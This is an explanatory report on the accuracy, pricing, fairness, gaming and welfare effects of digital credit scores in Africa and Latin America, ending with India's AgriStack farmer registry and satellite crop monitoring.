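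The most useful source was the type of phone and email account, which is a little uncomfortable. An applicant can build up a record of orders, but owning an Apple device mostly reflects having had the money to buy one. A score that relies on the type of device may be accurate and still do little for the poorer applicants the scheme was meant to reach.

The delivery records were more like a credit history, in that scores were more accurate for people with more orders. The AUC was 0.707 among people with two orders or fewer and 0.777 among those with 27 or more, so new users could still get a usable score.

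Chioda and colleagues also compiled results from other studies, and the table shows some of them. The South American row gives Björkegren and Grissen's figures for customers without a credit file.

| Borrowers | Records | Share with a bureau score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, South America | Call and text logs | None in this group | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Credit card holders, Mexico | Delivery orders, device details and others | None | 0.752 |
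| App borrowers without a history, India | Phone data, bank statements, salary slips | None in this group | 0.674 |
| App borrowers with a history, India | The same, plus a credit score | All in this group | 0.738 |
| Online borrowers, Germany | Device and email details, credit score | 94% | 0.734 |
| Credit card holders, several Asian countries | Supermarket loyalty cards, card spending | 50% | 0.679 |
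| Microcredit borrowers, Philippines | Facebook activity and social network | Not reported | 0.825 |
| Online borrowers, China | Calls, app use, credit history | All | 0.607 |
| Credit card holders, United States | Credit bureau files | All | 0.867 |

The AUCs in this table are not a reliable ranking of data sources, because each lender had its own definition of default and its own filter on applicants. If a lender has already turned away the obvious risks, the remaining borrowers are harder to tell apart and the same model gets a lower AUC. Comparisons within one group of borrowers are safer. The Indian rows suggest that missing credit histories reduce accuracy, while the South American study found no such reduction, probably because the files there contained so little. The Philippine result is among the highest in the table and relied on the kind of information about friends that Björkegren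 and Grissen chose not to use.

### Validate on a later period

When a lender tests a model on a random fifth of its customers, those customers borrowed in the same months as the ones used to train it. But the lender will use the model on people who apply later, when prices, jobs and phone tariffs have changed. The resulting loss of accuracy over time is called drift.

Suppose the telecom signed up many customers just before a holiday, when everybody was texting more, and this batch defaulted more often because the sales staff had been careless. A model trained on these data would link heavy texting with default. It would pass the random test, because the test customers include people from the same batch, but it would fail the following spring.

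Björkegren and Grissen split their customers by date, trained their models on the earlier half and predicted repayment in the later half. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and the logistic regression's from 0.76 to 0.60. Part of the drop comes from using only half of the phone data in each half of the test, not from change over time, and the estimates are noisy because there was only one later period. The drop is still large, since a model with an AUC of 0.60, given one borrower who repays and one who defaults, ranks the defaulter as the safer of the two about four times in ten.

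To remedy this, they had prepared models that compare customers only with others who got the offer in the same week, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole week. The weekly version of the random forest scored only 0.62 in the random test but 0.64 on the later period. In the random test, the logistic regression had the best phone-only result and the weekly forest had the worst. A lender that picked its model by that test, as is usual, would have picked the regression, which did worse than the weekly forest on later customers.

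The bureau models' accuracy changed little over time, but it was low to begin with, and every phone model was still more accurate on the later customers.

Chioda and colleagues tested their Mexican model on a random fifth of the same cardholders, so their AUC of 0.752 is comparable to the 0.76 from South America rather than the 0.60, and it may well fall when lenders use the model. When a proposal reports an AUC, it would be sensible to ask whether the test customers came after the training customers, and to plan for a noticeably lower figure if they did not.

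After launch, drift shows up as a gap between the predicted and actual default rates, usually in some score bands before others. A lender of 30-day loans can see this within a couple of months. A lender whose farm loans come due after harvest has to wait a year, so it should start with fewer loans.

### Set the cut-off and the price

A lender that uses credit scores still has to choose how much risk to accept. Björkegren and Grissen worked out what would have happened if the telecom had given credit only to the safer half of its customers. Among people with credit files, 9.7 percent of the safer half would have defaulted if the company had ranked them by bureau score, and 8.3 percent if it had used phone score. Among people without files whose phone scores would have put them in that same safer half, 6.6 percent defaulted.

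To turn these rates into prices, suppose that a defaulter repays nothing and that the lender has no other costs. If it lends $1 at a fee of f and a share p of borrowers default, it gets back (1 − p)(1 + f) dollars on average. It breaks even when this equals 1, so the fee has to be

f = p / (1 − p)

| Group receiving credit | Default rate | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|
| With a file, safer half by bureau score | 9.7% | 10.7% |
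| With a file, safer half by phone score | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Without a file, equally safe by phone score | 6.6% | 7.1% |

So people with no credit history could have had the cheapest credit. The telecom later adopted a scoring system much like the one in the study, which suggests it thought the gain was worthwhile.

But the savings are small. Ranking borrowers by phone score instead of bureau score prevents 14 defaults per 1,000 borrowers. With $30 of credit each, that saves $420, or 42 cents per borrower. A scoring method that needed a visit or an interview would cost more than it saved. The calculation uses the researchers' most cautious phone model and a test within the same period, so the savings on later customers could be larger or smaller.

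Lenders often go wrong by setting the cut-off from the average default risk of the people they approve. RappiCard's cut-off was a predicted default risk of 20 percent. With the new model and that cut-off, 9.8 percent of approved cardholders would have defaulted, because most of them were much safer than the limit. A fee of 10.9 percent would cover the average loss, but RappiCard would lose money on every borrower whose risk was above 9.8 percent, and the safer borrowers would cover those losses. To break even on the last person it accepts, at 20 percent risk, it would need a fee of 25 percent. In general, a lender that charges a fee of f should stop at a risk of f / (1 + f). An auditor can use this formula to check whether a scheme's cut-off matches its fee.

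A cut-off also excludes many people who would have repaid. In the South American data, the fifth of customers with the worst phone scores were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the best. If 11 percent defaulted overall and the rates for the middle groups fell in between, at most about 23 percent of the worst-scoring fifth defaulted, and at least three in four paid their bills.

### Check the errors separately for men and women

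A score can have a good overall AUC and still treat one group worse than another. This can happen when the same behaviour means different things in different groups. For example, ordering groceries late at night might be associated with default among men but not among women. If men make up most of the data, a single model will mostly reflect the pattern among men.

RappiCard's data contained 76,114 men and 46,928 women. Chioda and colleagues compared a single model that included gender as an indicator with separate models trained on men and women. With separate models and the same 20 percent cut-off, the lender would accept 12.3 percent of the women it would refuse with the single model, and refuse 4.0 percent of the women it would otherwise accept. Men were hardly affected. Using separate models lowered the overall AUC from 0.752 to 0.750 and raised the default rate among approved customers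 from 9.8 to 10.2 percent.

The researchers conclude that separate models find low-risk women whom the single model misses, with no real downside. Their figures support this less firmly than the researchers suggest. The AUC for women was slightly lower with the separate model, 0.740 against 0.744, so it did not rank women any better. It approved 57.7 percent of women instead of 54.2 percent. The published rates imply about 12 more approvals and 3 more defaults for every 1,000 people in the test data. That is roughly one default for every four extra loans, somewhat above the one in five that the lender accepts at the margin, though rounding makes the figure approximate.

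Approving more women may still be right if the single model overstated their risk. The lender can check by counting how many women with a predicted risk near 20 percent defaulted. If only 15 percent did, it was refusing women while accepting men with the same real risk. An audit of any score should make this comparison for each group it can identify, and should also report the share of good payers the lender refuses in each group.

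Björkegren and Grissen compared men with women and the capital with the rest of the country and found no wide differences, but their margins of error were large. A US mortgage study in Chioda and colleagues' compilation found an AUC of 0.887 for non-minority applicants and 0.840 for minority applicants. A lower AUC means more ranking errors, so lenders reject more minority applicants who would have repaid.

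The remedies a lender may use depend on the law. American lenders may not use gender or race in a credit model, which rules out separate models for each group. Mexico has no such ban, and since 2021 its banks have had to assume slightly lower default rates for women when they set money aside for losses. A lender that doesn't record gender can't run the checks above, which is an argument for collecting it even where the model may not use it. Singhal and ElShazly found that models rarely include gender and that only 12 percent of the firms they studied mentioned women in their public material. At Eshandi, the Zambian lender with the automatic approvals, women nonetheless scored slightly higher than men and were more likely to get repeat loans.

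### Expect borrowers to change their behaviour

All of this assumes that people behave the same way after a lender starts to score them, but some will use their phones differently once a loan depends on how they use them. In 2015 Bloomberg reported on a fraudster who spent months testing a phone lender with 30 SIM cards to work out its approval rule, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this kind of gaming in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations did not allow them to make loans, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. The weekly payments were similar to a typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, about $5. Participants did not have to repay the money, so they had, if anything,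 a stronger incentive to cheat than borrowers would.

In some weeks the participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed the researchers their normal behaviour. In others the app paid them for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent in the evening. The researchers varied the action and the payment at random so they could work out how hard each behaviour was to fake. They assumed that the effort grows with the square of the change. Someone who gets b cents per action and makes d extra ones then gains bd − ½cd², where c measures how hard that behaviour is to fake. This gain is largest when d = b / c.

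The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists c, a measure of how hard a behaviour is to change, for more than sixty kinds of behaviour. It is 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving a call. So a payment of 1 cent per action would produce about 33 extra texts a week, two extra outgoing calls, or one extra incoming call. Incoming calls are harder to increase because somebody else has to make them.

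The researchers used these estimates to build a second kind of scoring rule, which they call strategy-robust. An ordinary rule gives weight to whatever predicted the outcome in the past, but this one gives less weight to behavior that people can easily fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which reports one version of the experiment, compares the two kinds of rule for predicting income. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid almost the same for calls but deducted only 0.11 cents per text.

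In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it classified them as high-income or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an ordinary or a robust rule, and told some of them exactly how their rule worked. Showing people the rule reduced the ordinary rule's performance by 23 percent, but the robust rule's by only 9.3 percent.

Most of the damage from gaming comes from differences in how easily people can change their habits. If everybody sent eleven fewer texts, the ranking would stay the same. But people at the 90th percentile of this ability found it 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th, so the score partly measures how good people are at gaming it, which has no obvious connection with repaying loans.

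Participants who did not see the rule mostly guessed badly. When the app asked them to act like high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what high earners did, although the differences were within the range of chance. This seems to favour secrecy. Most lenders keep their rules secret and retrain their models when accuracy falls. But secrecy makes it hard for refused applicants to contest their scores, and it can fail suddenly, as the lender with the 30 SIM cards discovered. Retraining can fail too. In a simulation the researchers designed to show this risk, the retrained model gave heavy weight to an easily faked behaviour, dropped it once people had faked it, and then started using it again. It was still switching back and forth after a thousand rounds.

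A lender should not expect its own losses to match the 23 percent. The experiment's rules used three indicators each, so that people could understand them, and phone use predicted income very poorly to begin with, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation. A score built from hundreds of indicators is harder to fake. But as in the experiment, texts will probably be easier to fake than calls, and simple totals easier than patterns such as how much call length varies.

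Few lenders could afford to run such an experiment, but they may not need to. The researchers also surveyed people about how they would respond to the payments and used the answers to build a robust income rule. They predicted that, for participants who knew the rule, the average error would be $3.88 with the ordinary version, $3.64 with the one based on the survey and $3.59 with the one based on the experiment. If that holds up in practice, a few days of interviews would bring most of the benefit of the experiment.

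Some of the changes people make to improve their scores are welcome. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in their mobile-money accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. These savers also have more money to repay with, which they would not have if they had only stopped sending texts. Where two indicators predict repayment about equally well, a lender should choose the one that people can improve only by becoming better able to repay.

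## Test whether borrowers gain from digital loans

A lender can profit from a customer who is worse off for having borrowed. In Malawi, the telecom company Airtel offers a loan called Kutchova over its mobile-money service, for a fee of 10 percent over 15 days. A customer who repays a few minutes late pays another 12.5 percent, and after 15 more days a further 10 percent. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) found that the lender earned most from people who repaid in full but late, as happened with 47 percent of loans. A lender using a score trained to maximise profit would favour these borrowers. Training the score to predict repayment avoids that problem, but the score still doesn't measure whether the loan helped the borrower.

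Comparing borrowers with people the lender refused doesn't show whether the loans helped. The approved applicants had better scores, which often go with steadier incomes, so they would probably have done better even without the loans. Researchers need a comparison group that differs from the borrowers only in access to the loan.

### Two ways to find a comparison group

Many lenders approve everyone above a fixed score. Someone one point above the cut-off is much like someone one point below it, but only the first can borrow. A regression discontinuity design uses this accident. The researchers fit one line through the outcomes of people below the cut-off and another through those above, and measure the gap between the lines where they meet it:

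Y = α + βD + γ₁(X − c) + γ₂(X − c)D + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a household skipped meals, X is the person's score and c is the cut-off. D is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The slopes γ₁ and γ₂ capture how the outcome changes with the score in any case, ε is everything else that affects the outcome, and β is the effect of becoming eligible.

Comparing people just above and just below the lender's cut-off works if people cannot manipulate which side they fall on and nothing else changes at the cut-off. Researchers check whether unusually many people sit just above it, and whether age, schooling or past phone use jumps there. The design is cheap because it uses a rule the lender already applies, but the result holds only for people near the cut-off.

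The alternative is to approve some rejected applicants at random. A careful lender does this anyway to find out whether its refusals are right. If someone also surveys both the approved and the refused applicants, the same experiment shows whether the loans helped. It covers everyone the lender would normally turn away, including those far below the cut-off, provided the researchers keep track of everyone they randomised.

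In both designs, some eligible people never borrow and some ineligible people get a loan later, so the measured gap is the effect of being eligible, not of borrowing. Suppose eligibility raises the share of people who borrow by 25 percentage points and lowers the share who skip meals by 5 points. Dividing 5 by 0.25 gives a 20-point reduction among those who borrowed because they became eligible. The division is valid only if eligibility affects skipped meals only through borrowing, and not, for example, through the comfort of knowing a loan is available.

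Researchers have used these designs with four lenders in Africa.

| Loan | Price | Typical loan | Comparison | Time to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | 7.5% for 30 days | $4.80 | Score cut-off | 18 to 24 months |
| Kutchova, Malawi | 10% for 15 days | $1.40 | Score cut-off | 3 to 9 months |
| Branch, Nigeria | 15 to 22% a month | $15 | Random approval | 3 months |
| Tala, Kenya | 15% for 27 days | $36 | Random approval, then matching | 5 months |

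### M-Shwari: fewer sacrifices after a shock

The telecom company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari in 2012 as a savings and loan account on M-PESA, Kenya's main mobile-money service. Within two years it had more than 4.5 million active users, nearly a fifth of the country's adults. If a borrower has not repaid after 30 days, the bank extends the loan by 30 days and charges another 7.5 percent of the balance. If the loan is still unpaid after 120 days, the bank reports the borrower to a credit bureau.

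The bank scores customers from their M-PESA and Safaricom records when they open an account. It never tells them the score, so they cannot aim for the cut-off. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) sampled 6,000 people who opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off, and reached 4,136 of them by phone.

By then 34 percent of those above the cut-off had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 21 percent of those below, who could become eligible later by saving in the account. Borrowers had taken about $40 in total over 18 months. The loans did not replace other credit. These households had little of it, and only 6 percent had borrowed from a bank in the previous two years.

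Nearly nine in ten households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a lost job or the death of livestock. About 68 percent of the affected households below the cut-off had gone without something as a result. Households of eligible customers were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without, and the loans seemed to help most after an illness or a death in the family. They were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to spend money on education. The researchers' explanation is that households that can borrow for medicine still have money for school fees. Savings, productive assets and total consumption did not rise.

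The result on shocks is encouraging but fragile. Its standard error is 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points. Across the whole sample, 63.3 percent of people above the cut-off and 62.8 percent of those below had cut spending after a shock. The benefit appears only after the researchers adjust for how hardship changes with the score. The near-identical averages seem to imply that hardship rose with the score on each side of the cut-off, which is unexpected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did get similar estimates with narrower ranges of scores.

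In *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, a review of eight studies, Park, Blumenstock and Robinson (2022) calculated that people who borrowed because they had become eligible got about $42 of extra credit. According to bank records, eligibility raised the share who borrowed by 24 percentage points, so a 6.3-point effect of eligibility would mean a 26-point effect among the people it led to borrow. That is a large effect for $42 spread over 18 months. It is possible if $5 arrives on the day a child needs a clinic, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

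### Branch in Nigeria: less depression, no more income

*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of how digital loans affect borrowers' welfare. The trial covered 46,937 new applicants to a Nigerian app lender, which Park and colleagues identify as Branch. The lender approved half of them regardless of score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual rule to the other half. It also set the maximum first loan at random, between about $3 and $36.

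About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 people. Automatic approval raised borrowing by $30 among applicants whom the lender would normally have refused. It also raised their well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 61st percentile. The researchers measured well-being by combining life satisfaction with a standard nine-question test for depression, and most of the gain came from the depression test. Income, spending, ability to cope with shocks and women's say in the household did not change significantly, and the researchers could rule out large changes in either direction. Offering people a larger first loan made no difference to their well-being.

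The gain in well-being is surprisingly large. An earlier version of the paper, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), compares it with cash transfer programmes, which improve mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average and give people $956, adjusted for local prices. The extra loans in Nigeria came to $86 on the same basis, and borrowers had to repay them. The researchers think a small sum may matter more when someone has just asked for it than when a programme sends it on a schedule.

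A less favorable explanation is that borrowers had not yet repaid 46 percent of the credit when they took the survey, so they had felt more of the benefit of spending than the burden of repayment. Those who took part also may not have been typical. Everyone in the trial got an invitation by text message, but only about one in thirty ended up in the analysis, and people in trouble with a lender may not answer a message about their loans. Of the borrowers who took part, 23 percent had already defaulted at least once.

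The researchers also repeated the Kenyan measure of going without after a shock and found an effect of 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.7. This estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the Kenyan result.

### Kutchova in Malawi: explaining the fees raised demand

Most people who became eligible for Kutchova could borrow only 1,000 kwacha, about the price of a kilogram of rice. Brailovskaya and colleagues compared customers on either side of the cut-off and found that eligibility raised borrowing by about $2 over nine months. It also raised the share satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55 percent. A broader index of financial security didn't change. Almost nobody used the loans to cope with a shock, which is unsurprising because the median shock cost $26.

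Borrowers repaid only 38 percent of loans in full and on time. If a loan was unpaid when it fell due, Airtel added a late fee and then took whatever it could from the customer's mobile-money account. It recovered about a fifth of overdue loans in full within a day. Those borrowers already had the money in their accounts but paid a 12.5 percent penalty because they hadn't transferred it in time. Fewer than half of borrowers knew about the late fee. Airtel's published terms listed it as 2.5 percent, and the researchers learned the real figure only when they received the loan records.

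They then tested whether explaining the terms would help. A randomly chosen group of newly eligible customers got an automated phone call of about 15 minutes that covered the fee, the due date, the late fees and the alternative of using savings. The call improved knowledge of the terms, but it also raised the share who borrowed over the next nine months by 1.9 percentage points, from 40.6 percent. It did not make customers more likely to repay a given loan on time, and because they took more loans, the share who defaulted at least once rose by 1.6 points, from 19.7 percent.

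About 65 percent of the people who took the call said it made the loan seem cheaper than they had thought. That was reasonable, because village savings groups charged over 20 percent for about two months and moneylenders about 36 percent. A shorter call that only reminded people of the loan did not raise demand, so advertising alone does not explain the effect.

The experiment has a flaw, though. The call quoted the published late fee of 2.5 percent, which was not the true figure. The researchers doubt that this matters, since most customers had not known there was a late fee, but nobody has tested how customers would respond to the true one. The group that got the call had also been borrowing slightly more beforehand, and the researchers adjusted for this.

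A scheme should explain its terms because people are entitled to know them, but it shouldn't rely on those explanations to prevent unwise borrowing. Changing the product may work better. For example, Airtel could collect repayments a few minutes before the deadline rather than a few minutes after. Park and colleagues describe an online lender in Mexico that processed applications in batches, so some people happened to wait longer for their money. Roughly doubling the wait cut defaults by 21 percent.

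### Tala in Kenya: the lender's data supply the results

*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. The paper does not name the lender, but Tala (2025) publicised the results and thanked its own data science team for its part in them. From April 2018, the lender approved a small, randomly chosen share of the applicants its score had rejected. The study's 20,092 observations are loan applications, two for each of 5,023 randomly approved people and two for each of the refused applicants matched with them.

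Between their first and last applications, about five months apart, the approved borrowers did better than the matched applicants on every measure. Relative to the matched applicants, the average sum mentioned in the text messages they received rose by 14.9 percent, their average M-PESA balance by 8.2 percent, the number of cities they visited by 9.4 percent and their reported income by 20.8 percent. They were also 23.5 percent more likely to report having work.

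The income figure is hard to believe as an effect of the loans. Applicants reported earning $282 a month on average, so a 20.8 percent gain would be about $59 a month, more than one and a half times the average loan of $36. The microcredit trials found gains of a few dollars a fortnight from much larger loans.

The random approval was sound, but the comparison built on it was not fully random. Tala collected most of the data when people applied for a loan, so the main analysis covers only people who applied again. It doesn't accept new applications from people who have not repaid, so defaulters dropped out of the approved group, while refused applicants had no loan to default on. Refused applicants who came back may have done so because they had lost work, and the share of them with a job fell. Matching people by credit score and application date cannot remove this kind of difference.

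Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using data the app collects every month, whether or not someone applies again. They found gains in text-message sums, balances and travel in this larger sample too. But the data stop when a person deletes the app, and defaulters have an obvious reason to delete it.

As outcome measures, phone records do not depend on memory and cost almost nothing to collect from thousands of people, but a loan changes them. When borrowers spend or repay through M-PESA, each transfer can produce a text message that mentions a sum. The researchers excluded Tala's own messages and everything from the first 24 hours after an application, which removes some of this effect, but messages from later spending remain. Data on income and employment came from the loan application form, where applicants have a reason to make themselves look creditworthy, and people who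 have borrowed several times may have learned how. An independent survey of even a few hundred people from each group, including defaulters, would show whether the phone measures track what borrowers earn.

### When Kenya capped interest rates

If digital loans help a little and cost a lot, one remedy is to make them cheaper by law. In September 2016 Kenya capped bank lending rates at four points above the central bank's base rate, or 14.5 percent a year. The cap did not apply to M-Shwari because its bank had registered the 7.5 percent charge as a "facilitation fee" rather than interest. Two rival phone loans, from KCB and Equity Bank, had to cut their rates from as much as 6 and 9 percent a month to about 1.1 percent.

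*Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* (Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj, 2026) used daily M-Shwari records from 46 days on either side of the change. The rival banks had begun to lend only to safer customers because, under the break-even rule for cut-offs, a lender that charges 7.5 percent can accept a default risk of up to 7 percent, but one that charges 1.1 percent can accept only 1.1 percent.

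Riskier customers therefore turned to M-Shwari. The chance that a customer took an M-Shwari loan on a given day rose by about a tenth, from 1.8 percent. Low scorers also saved more in their accounts, apparently to raise their credit limits. Safer customers could now get cheaper loans elsewhere, so they borrowed less from M-Shwari, and the bank raised their limits to try to keep them.

The researchers estimated the effect on welfare with a model in which a borrower's gain depends on the loan size multiplied by (v − i), where i is the price of each shilling borrowed and v is what that shilling is worth to the borrower. They used people's choices to estimate v, which averaged about 0.25, more than three times M-Shwari's fee. According to the model, the cap slightly lowered average welfare. High scorers gained a little from cheaper loans, while low scorers lost substantially because they had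 fewer lenders to choose from. If the cap had also covered M-Shwari, the model predicts that low scorers would have had no digital credit from any of these banks and high scorers would have gained more.

There is good evidence that the cap shifted risky borrowers from one lender to another, at least for the first weeks. The welfare figures are less informative because the model assumes that people who choose a loan are better off with it, even if they didn't know about the late fee. Narayanan and colleagues therefore show who loses access under a cap, and the trials are meant to test whether that loss hurts people.

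### Real help or expensive debt

People who think these loans help borrowers can point to the Kenyan result on shocks and to borrowers' own opinions. In Nigeria, 94 percent of those surveyed did not regret borrowing. The cost can also be modest in absolute terms. An M-Shwari customer who borrows $40 over 18 months and repays on time pays $3 in fees, a small price for not having to skip medicine.

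Sceptics answer that if the loans helped, a household that borrows month after month at these prices should eventually be better off. Outside the Tala study, no researchers found higher incomes or savings. Park and colleagues conclude that the average effects are neither very positive nor very negative. Critics also argue that opaque terms can draw people deep into debt. An average could hide this harm if many borrowers gain a little and a few lose a lot.

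The Kutchova records offer some evidence on who pays the most. Nearly half of borrowers paid late fees at least twice. These borrowers tended to be young, and among those with the smallest credit limit the better educated paid more, so the fees did not fall mainly on the poorest. The sums were trivial on loans of $1.40, but the same 12.5 percent penalty on a $36 loan would cost $4.50 each time.

Judging by the trials, loans from large, established lenders are unlikely to seriously harm the average new borrower within a few months. The loans may help borrowers cope with shocks, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one study, and two others did not confirm it. The business case for a scheme should therefore treat this benefit as a hypothesis and assume no rise in income. The trials provide little reassurance about smaller lending apps, which rarely share their records with researchers,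 and none of the four studies measured harassment by debt collectors.

### What a longer trial would have to measure

A useful trial would run for at least two years, because a household needs to go through several emergencies and several rounds of repayment before anyone can tell whether the loans left it better prepared. Researchers should ask what families went without to repay, as well as what they went without after a shock. They should add up fees, penalties and debts across all lenders, because people may repay one app with a loan from another, and record whether a credit bureau listed any borrowers as defaulters. They should measure depression again after people have repaid.

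An independent survey team would have to follow everyone in the trial, including those who defaulted, changed their number or deleted the app. To find out whether the loans harm a minority, the team can use details recorded before approval to predict who would pay late, then compare people with the same prediction in the approved and refused groups. The Malawi fingerprinting study used this method for risky farmers. The team cannot compare actual late payers with everyone else, because nobody in the refused group had a payment to miss.

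Such a trial must also be large enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of δ in a share p, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²

people. If 68 percent of affected households go without something, detecting a fall of 6.3 points takes about 860 households in each group, and detecting a fall of 3 points takes about 3,800. Weak take-up raises the number quickly. Suppose a loan lowers a borrower's own risk of going without by 12.5 points, but approval raises the share who borrow by only 24 points, as with M-Shwari. The difference between the groups is then only 3 points. If everyone approved took a loan and nobody else did, about 220 households in each group would be enough.

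The lender can keep the difference large by testing only people who have just applied for a loan and keeping each applicant in the same group when they apply again. People in the comparison group would lose nothing if the lender would have refused them anyway. The lender could also randomly vary the fee for approved applicants, say between 3 and 10 percent. That would directly show how much a lower price helps the people who still get loans, which Narayanan and colleagues had to infer from a model.

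## Register farmers and monitor their fields

Most farmers repay loans from their harvest, which phone records contain little about. A bank that wants to judge a harvest in advance has to know who farms a plot and what is growing there. A ministry needs the same information to pay subsidies or crop insurance. A farmer registry is a government list that gives each farmer an ID and links it to land and crop records. Surveyors or satellites then record what is growing. A registry and field monitoring each help little without the other, because a satellite image of healthy wheat doesn't show a bank whose wheat it is, and a registry entry may describe a field that nobody has planted for years.

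### How AgriStack links farmers, plots and crops

India is building both through AgriStack, part of the Digital Agriculture Mission that its cabinet approved in September 2024. AgriStack consists of three registries, covering farmers, village maps and the crops on each plot, according to the agriculture ministry's account in ICRISAT's *Digital Public Infrastructure for Agriculture*.

The Indian government says AgriStack will close gaps in the country's farm data, according to Business Standard's *AgriStack DPI to plug gaps in data collection system, says government* (2026). Farmers currently have to produce fresh documents for every loan or subsidy, and officials check them by hand. *The building blocks of AgriStack*, an explainer from the consultancy MicroSave, says that neither the central government nor the states have a clear idea of who qualifies as a farmer.

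To build the registry, each state numbers the plots in its land records. Software then groups the plots in a village that seem to belong to one owner, using other lists that include Aadhaar numbers (India's national ID), such as those for cash transfers and crop insurance. The owner claims the group of plots online or at a government camp, and the software scores how closely the name on the claim matches the name in the land record. Claims that score 80 or more out of 100 are approved automatically, and officials check those that score between 30 and 80. If the score is 30 or less, somebody has to correct the record. The farmer receives a ten-digit number plus a check digit, which helps to catch typing errors.

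The name score is a weak point. Some states put aliases or forms of address in the name field, which lowers a rightful owner's score. A high score shows only that two names match, and two cousins in a village may have the same name. Land records also go out of date when heirs don't report a death.

The map registry links each plot to its location. A minister told the Parliament of India in July 2025 that the crop survey cannot start in a village until officials have matched the village's map to geographic coordinates. Surveyors then record the crop on each plot in a phone app. So people in the fields still collect most of the crop data, though the government expects satellites to reduce the need for visits.

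Plot numbers link the three registries. If a woman's ID lists plots 112 and 118, the map gives their outlines and the survey might show wheat on 112 and mustard on 118. With her consent, a bank can retrieve these records through a shared data gateway. But if nobody recorded that she inherited plot 118 from her father, her ID will not list it, and the bank will not find the mustard even though the surveyor entered it correctly. Each state owns the data in its own registry, according to another answer in the Parliament of India.

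### What the ID is for, and how far it has spread

India had issued 116.4 million farmer IDs by the end of November 2026, five months ahead of schedule, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026). A crore is ten million. The table's other rows come from answers in the Parliament of India and from BioVoice News' *India creates over 10.31 crore Farmer IDs under AgriStack* (2026).

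| Date of count | Farmer IDs | Latest crop survey | Districts | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 68.7 million | Winter 2024–25 | 492 | 235 million |
| February 2026 | 84.8 million | Monsoon 2025 | 604 | 285 million |
| August 2026 | 103.1 million | Winter 2025–26 | 648 | 313 million |
| November 2026 | 116.4 million | Winter 2026–27 | 676 | 369 million |

These counts deserve some caution. For winter 2024–25, the ministry's account in ICRISAT gives 253 million plots in the same 492 districts, while the figure given to parliament was 235 million. The difference may be due to two swapped digits.

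The number of IDs also does not show how many farmers the registry has reached. There are already more IDs than India's estimated 110 million landowning farmers, a figure from *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. This may be because the registry covers owners of farmland, including city people who bought it as an investment. It does not yet cover tenants and sharecroppers, many of whom struggle with the new systems, as Shagun (2026) reports in *Digitisation rush*.

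Governments use the ID for Kisan Credit Card loans (subsidised working capital for farmers), crop insurance, distributing farm inputs, disaster relief and buying crops at a guaranteed price. IANS reports that after crop losses in the 2025 monsoon season, Maharashtra sent over 140 billion rupees to 8.9 million farmers within five days, an average of about 15,700 rupees each. Chhattisgarh used the ID and the crop survey to buy paddy from more than 3.2 million farmers in one season. Crop records make it harder for traders to buy cheap rice elsewhere and sell it to the state in a farmer's name.

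Maharashtra's payments are the best evidence for the government's case, because money helps more in the week after a flood than months later. But the five days cover only the transfers, and the factsheet does not include how long the state took to assess the damage or to pay after earlier disasters.

### From satellite images to a crop label

A satellite such as Europe's Sentinel-2 photographs the same field every five days or so and measures light that human eyes can't detect. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. The Normalized Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI), which Voiland (2024), in *Smoky Skies Over the Indo-Gangetic Plain*, describes as a measure of the land's greenness, compares the two:

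NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

N is the share of near-infrared light that the field reflects, and R is the share of red light it reflects. A dense crop that reflects 45 percent of the near-infrared and 5 percent of the red has an index of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 25 percent of the near-infrared and 20 percent of the red has an index of 0.11.

A single image rarely shows which crop is in a field, since wheat and mustard, for example, are both green in January. Analysts therefore plot the vegetation index over the season. In Punjab, a rice field turns green in July and bare in October, while sugarcane stays green for most of the year. Other wavelengths also help, for example by distinguishing flooded fields where farmers have just transplanted rice.

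The model is also trained on examples that staff collect by visiting a sample of fields and recording each one's crop and location. A classifier, often a random forest like the one in the South American credit study, uses them to identify which curves match which crop. AgriStack's survey could supply a very large number of examples.

The model labels pixels, but a bank or ministry needs a label for each plot, so software lays the plot outlines over the image and assigns each plot the most common label inside it. Where nobody has mapped the plots, another model has to trace the boundaries from the image, which adds more errors.

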